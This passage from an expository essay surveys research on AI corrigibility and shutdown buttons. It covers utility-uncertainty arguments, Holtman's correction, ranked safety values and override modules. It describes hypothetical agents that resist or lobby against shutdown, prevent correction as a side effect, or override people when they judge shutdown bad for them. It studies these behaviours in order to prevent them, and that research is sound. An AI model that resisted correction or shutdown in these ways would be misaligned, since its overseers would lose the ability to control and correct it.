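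Vendrov (2022), in *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment*, thinks that Yudkowsky's objection combines two other problems, a bad prior and the disadvantage of keeping one's beliefs accurate when competitors don't. If the prior includes the true utility function and a very capable machine concludes that shutdown would be bad for people, the machine is probably right. Vendrov admits that an adequate prior, such as one covering every function a computer program can calculate, is easy to describe but may be impossible to reason with in practice.

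AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Vendrov's essay that designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data, and that many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted they could find one. He reports that Russell thinks finding such a procedure may be very hard in the long run, but that cognitive scientists might keep up with AI, so that machines always have a good enough estimate of what people want. On that view, uncertainty is useful because it gives researchers more time.

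Even a very broad prior might not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a machine that considered every combination of goal and planner would always be uncertain about what Ann wants. But this would give it no reason to ask her, because her answer would fit opposite goals equally well. Its designers would have to add normative assumptions, and they could get those wrong.

Recent work has made the method more practical without removing these conditions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helps effectively in the video game Minecraft while uncertain among more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a game, however, the designers can make sure that the true goal is among them. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference still depends on well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human, and no other way to get the same information. *The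 AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring to people. If they did so only to get the right behaviour, the machine's uncertainty would itself be a tool.

### Accepting a replacement

On the tool view, people can correct an agent even if it doesn't believe in a true utility function. Its designers can give it a working function and arrange for it to accept a new one. In Holtman's car factory example, people press a button to change the agent's function, and whether the agent tries to influence the timing depends on how much utility it gets for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it doesn't lobby. When people press the button, Holtman's correction calculates the amount needed to remove the incentive to lobby, so nobody has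 to guess it beforehand. He proves that, outside hostile worlds, his design meets five requirements for a shutdown button. One of them, which earlier designs failed, is that any successors the agent builds must also obey the button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that lead an agent to accept any update at any time. The agent doesn't have to see an update as evidence, so the human doesn't have to be rational. But the agent may do serious damage before anyone asks for a change, and it may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else.

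Some designers abandon the single utility function. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a broad class if the agent maximises its discounted total. Nayebi instead uses a small set of separate, ranked values. Benavoli and colleagues similarly rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every other task. An agent with this ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no chance of finishing its task, however good, makes up for even a tiny chance of disobeying, so no ordinary utility function can represent it. If the agent can always do something to make obedience slightly more likely, it may never work on its task, which is a more extreme version of the behaviour that Holtman feared from large penalties.

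The tool view also makes an agent less stable. The machine with the envelope can check whether a press of the switch is evidence about its target, and can ignore a press by a toddler. An agent that simply accepts replacements can't make this check, so its designers have to add a rule about who may replace its function. Carey prefers to put the override in a small module that engineers can check thoroughly, and wants the rest of the agent to have no incentive to remove it. Engineers still have to build that module correctly, and the agent has to protect it while letting people change everything else. Without some lasting part like this, an agent that loves books would not object if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them.
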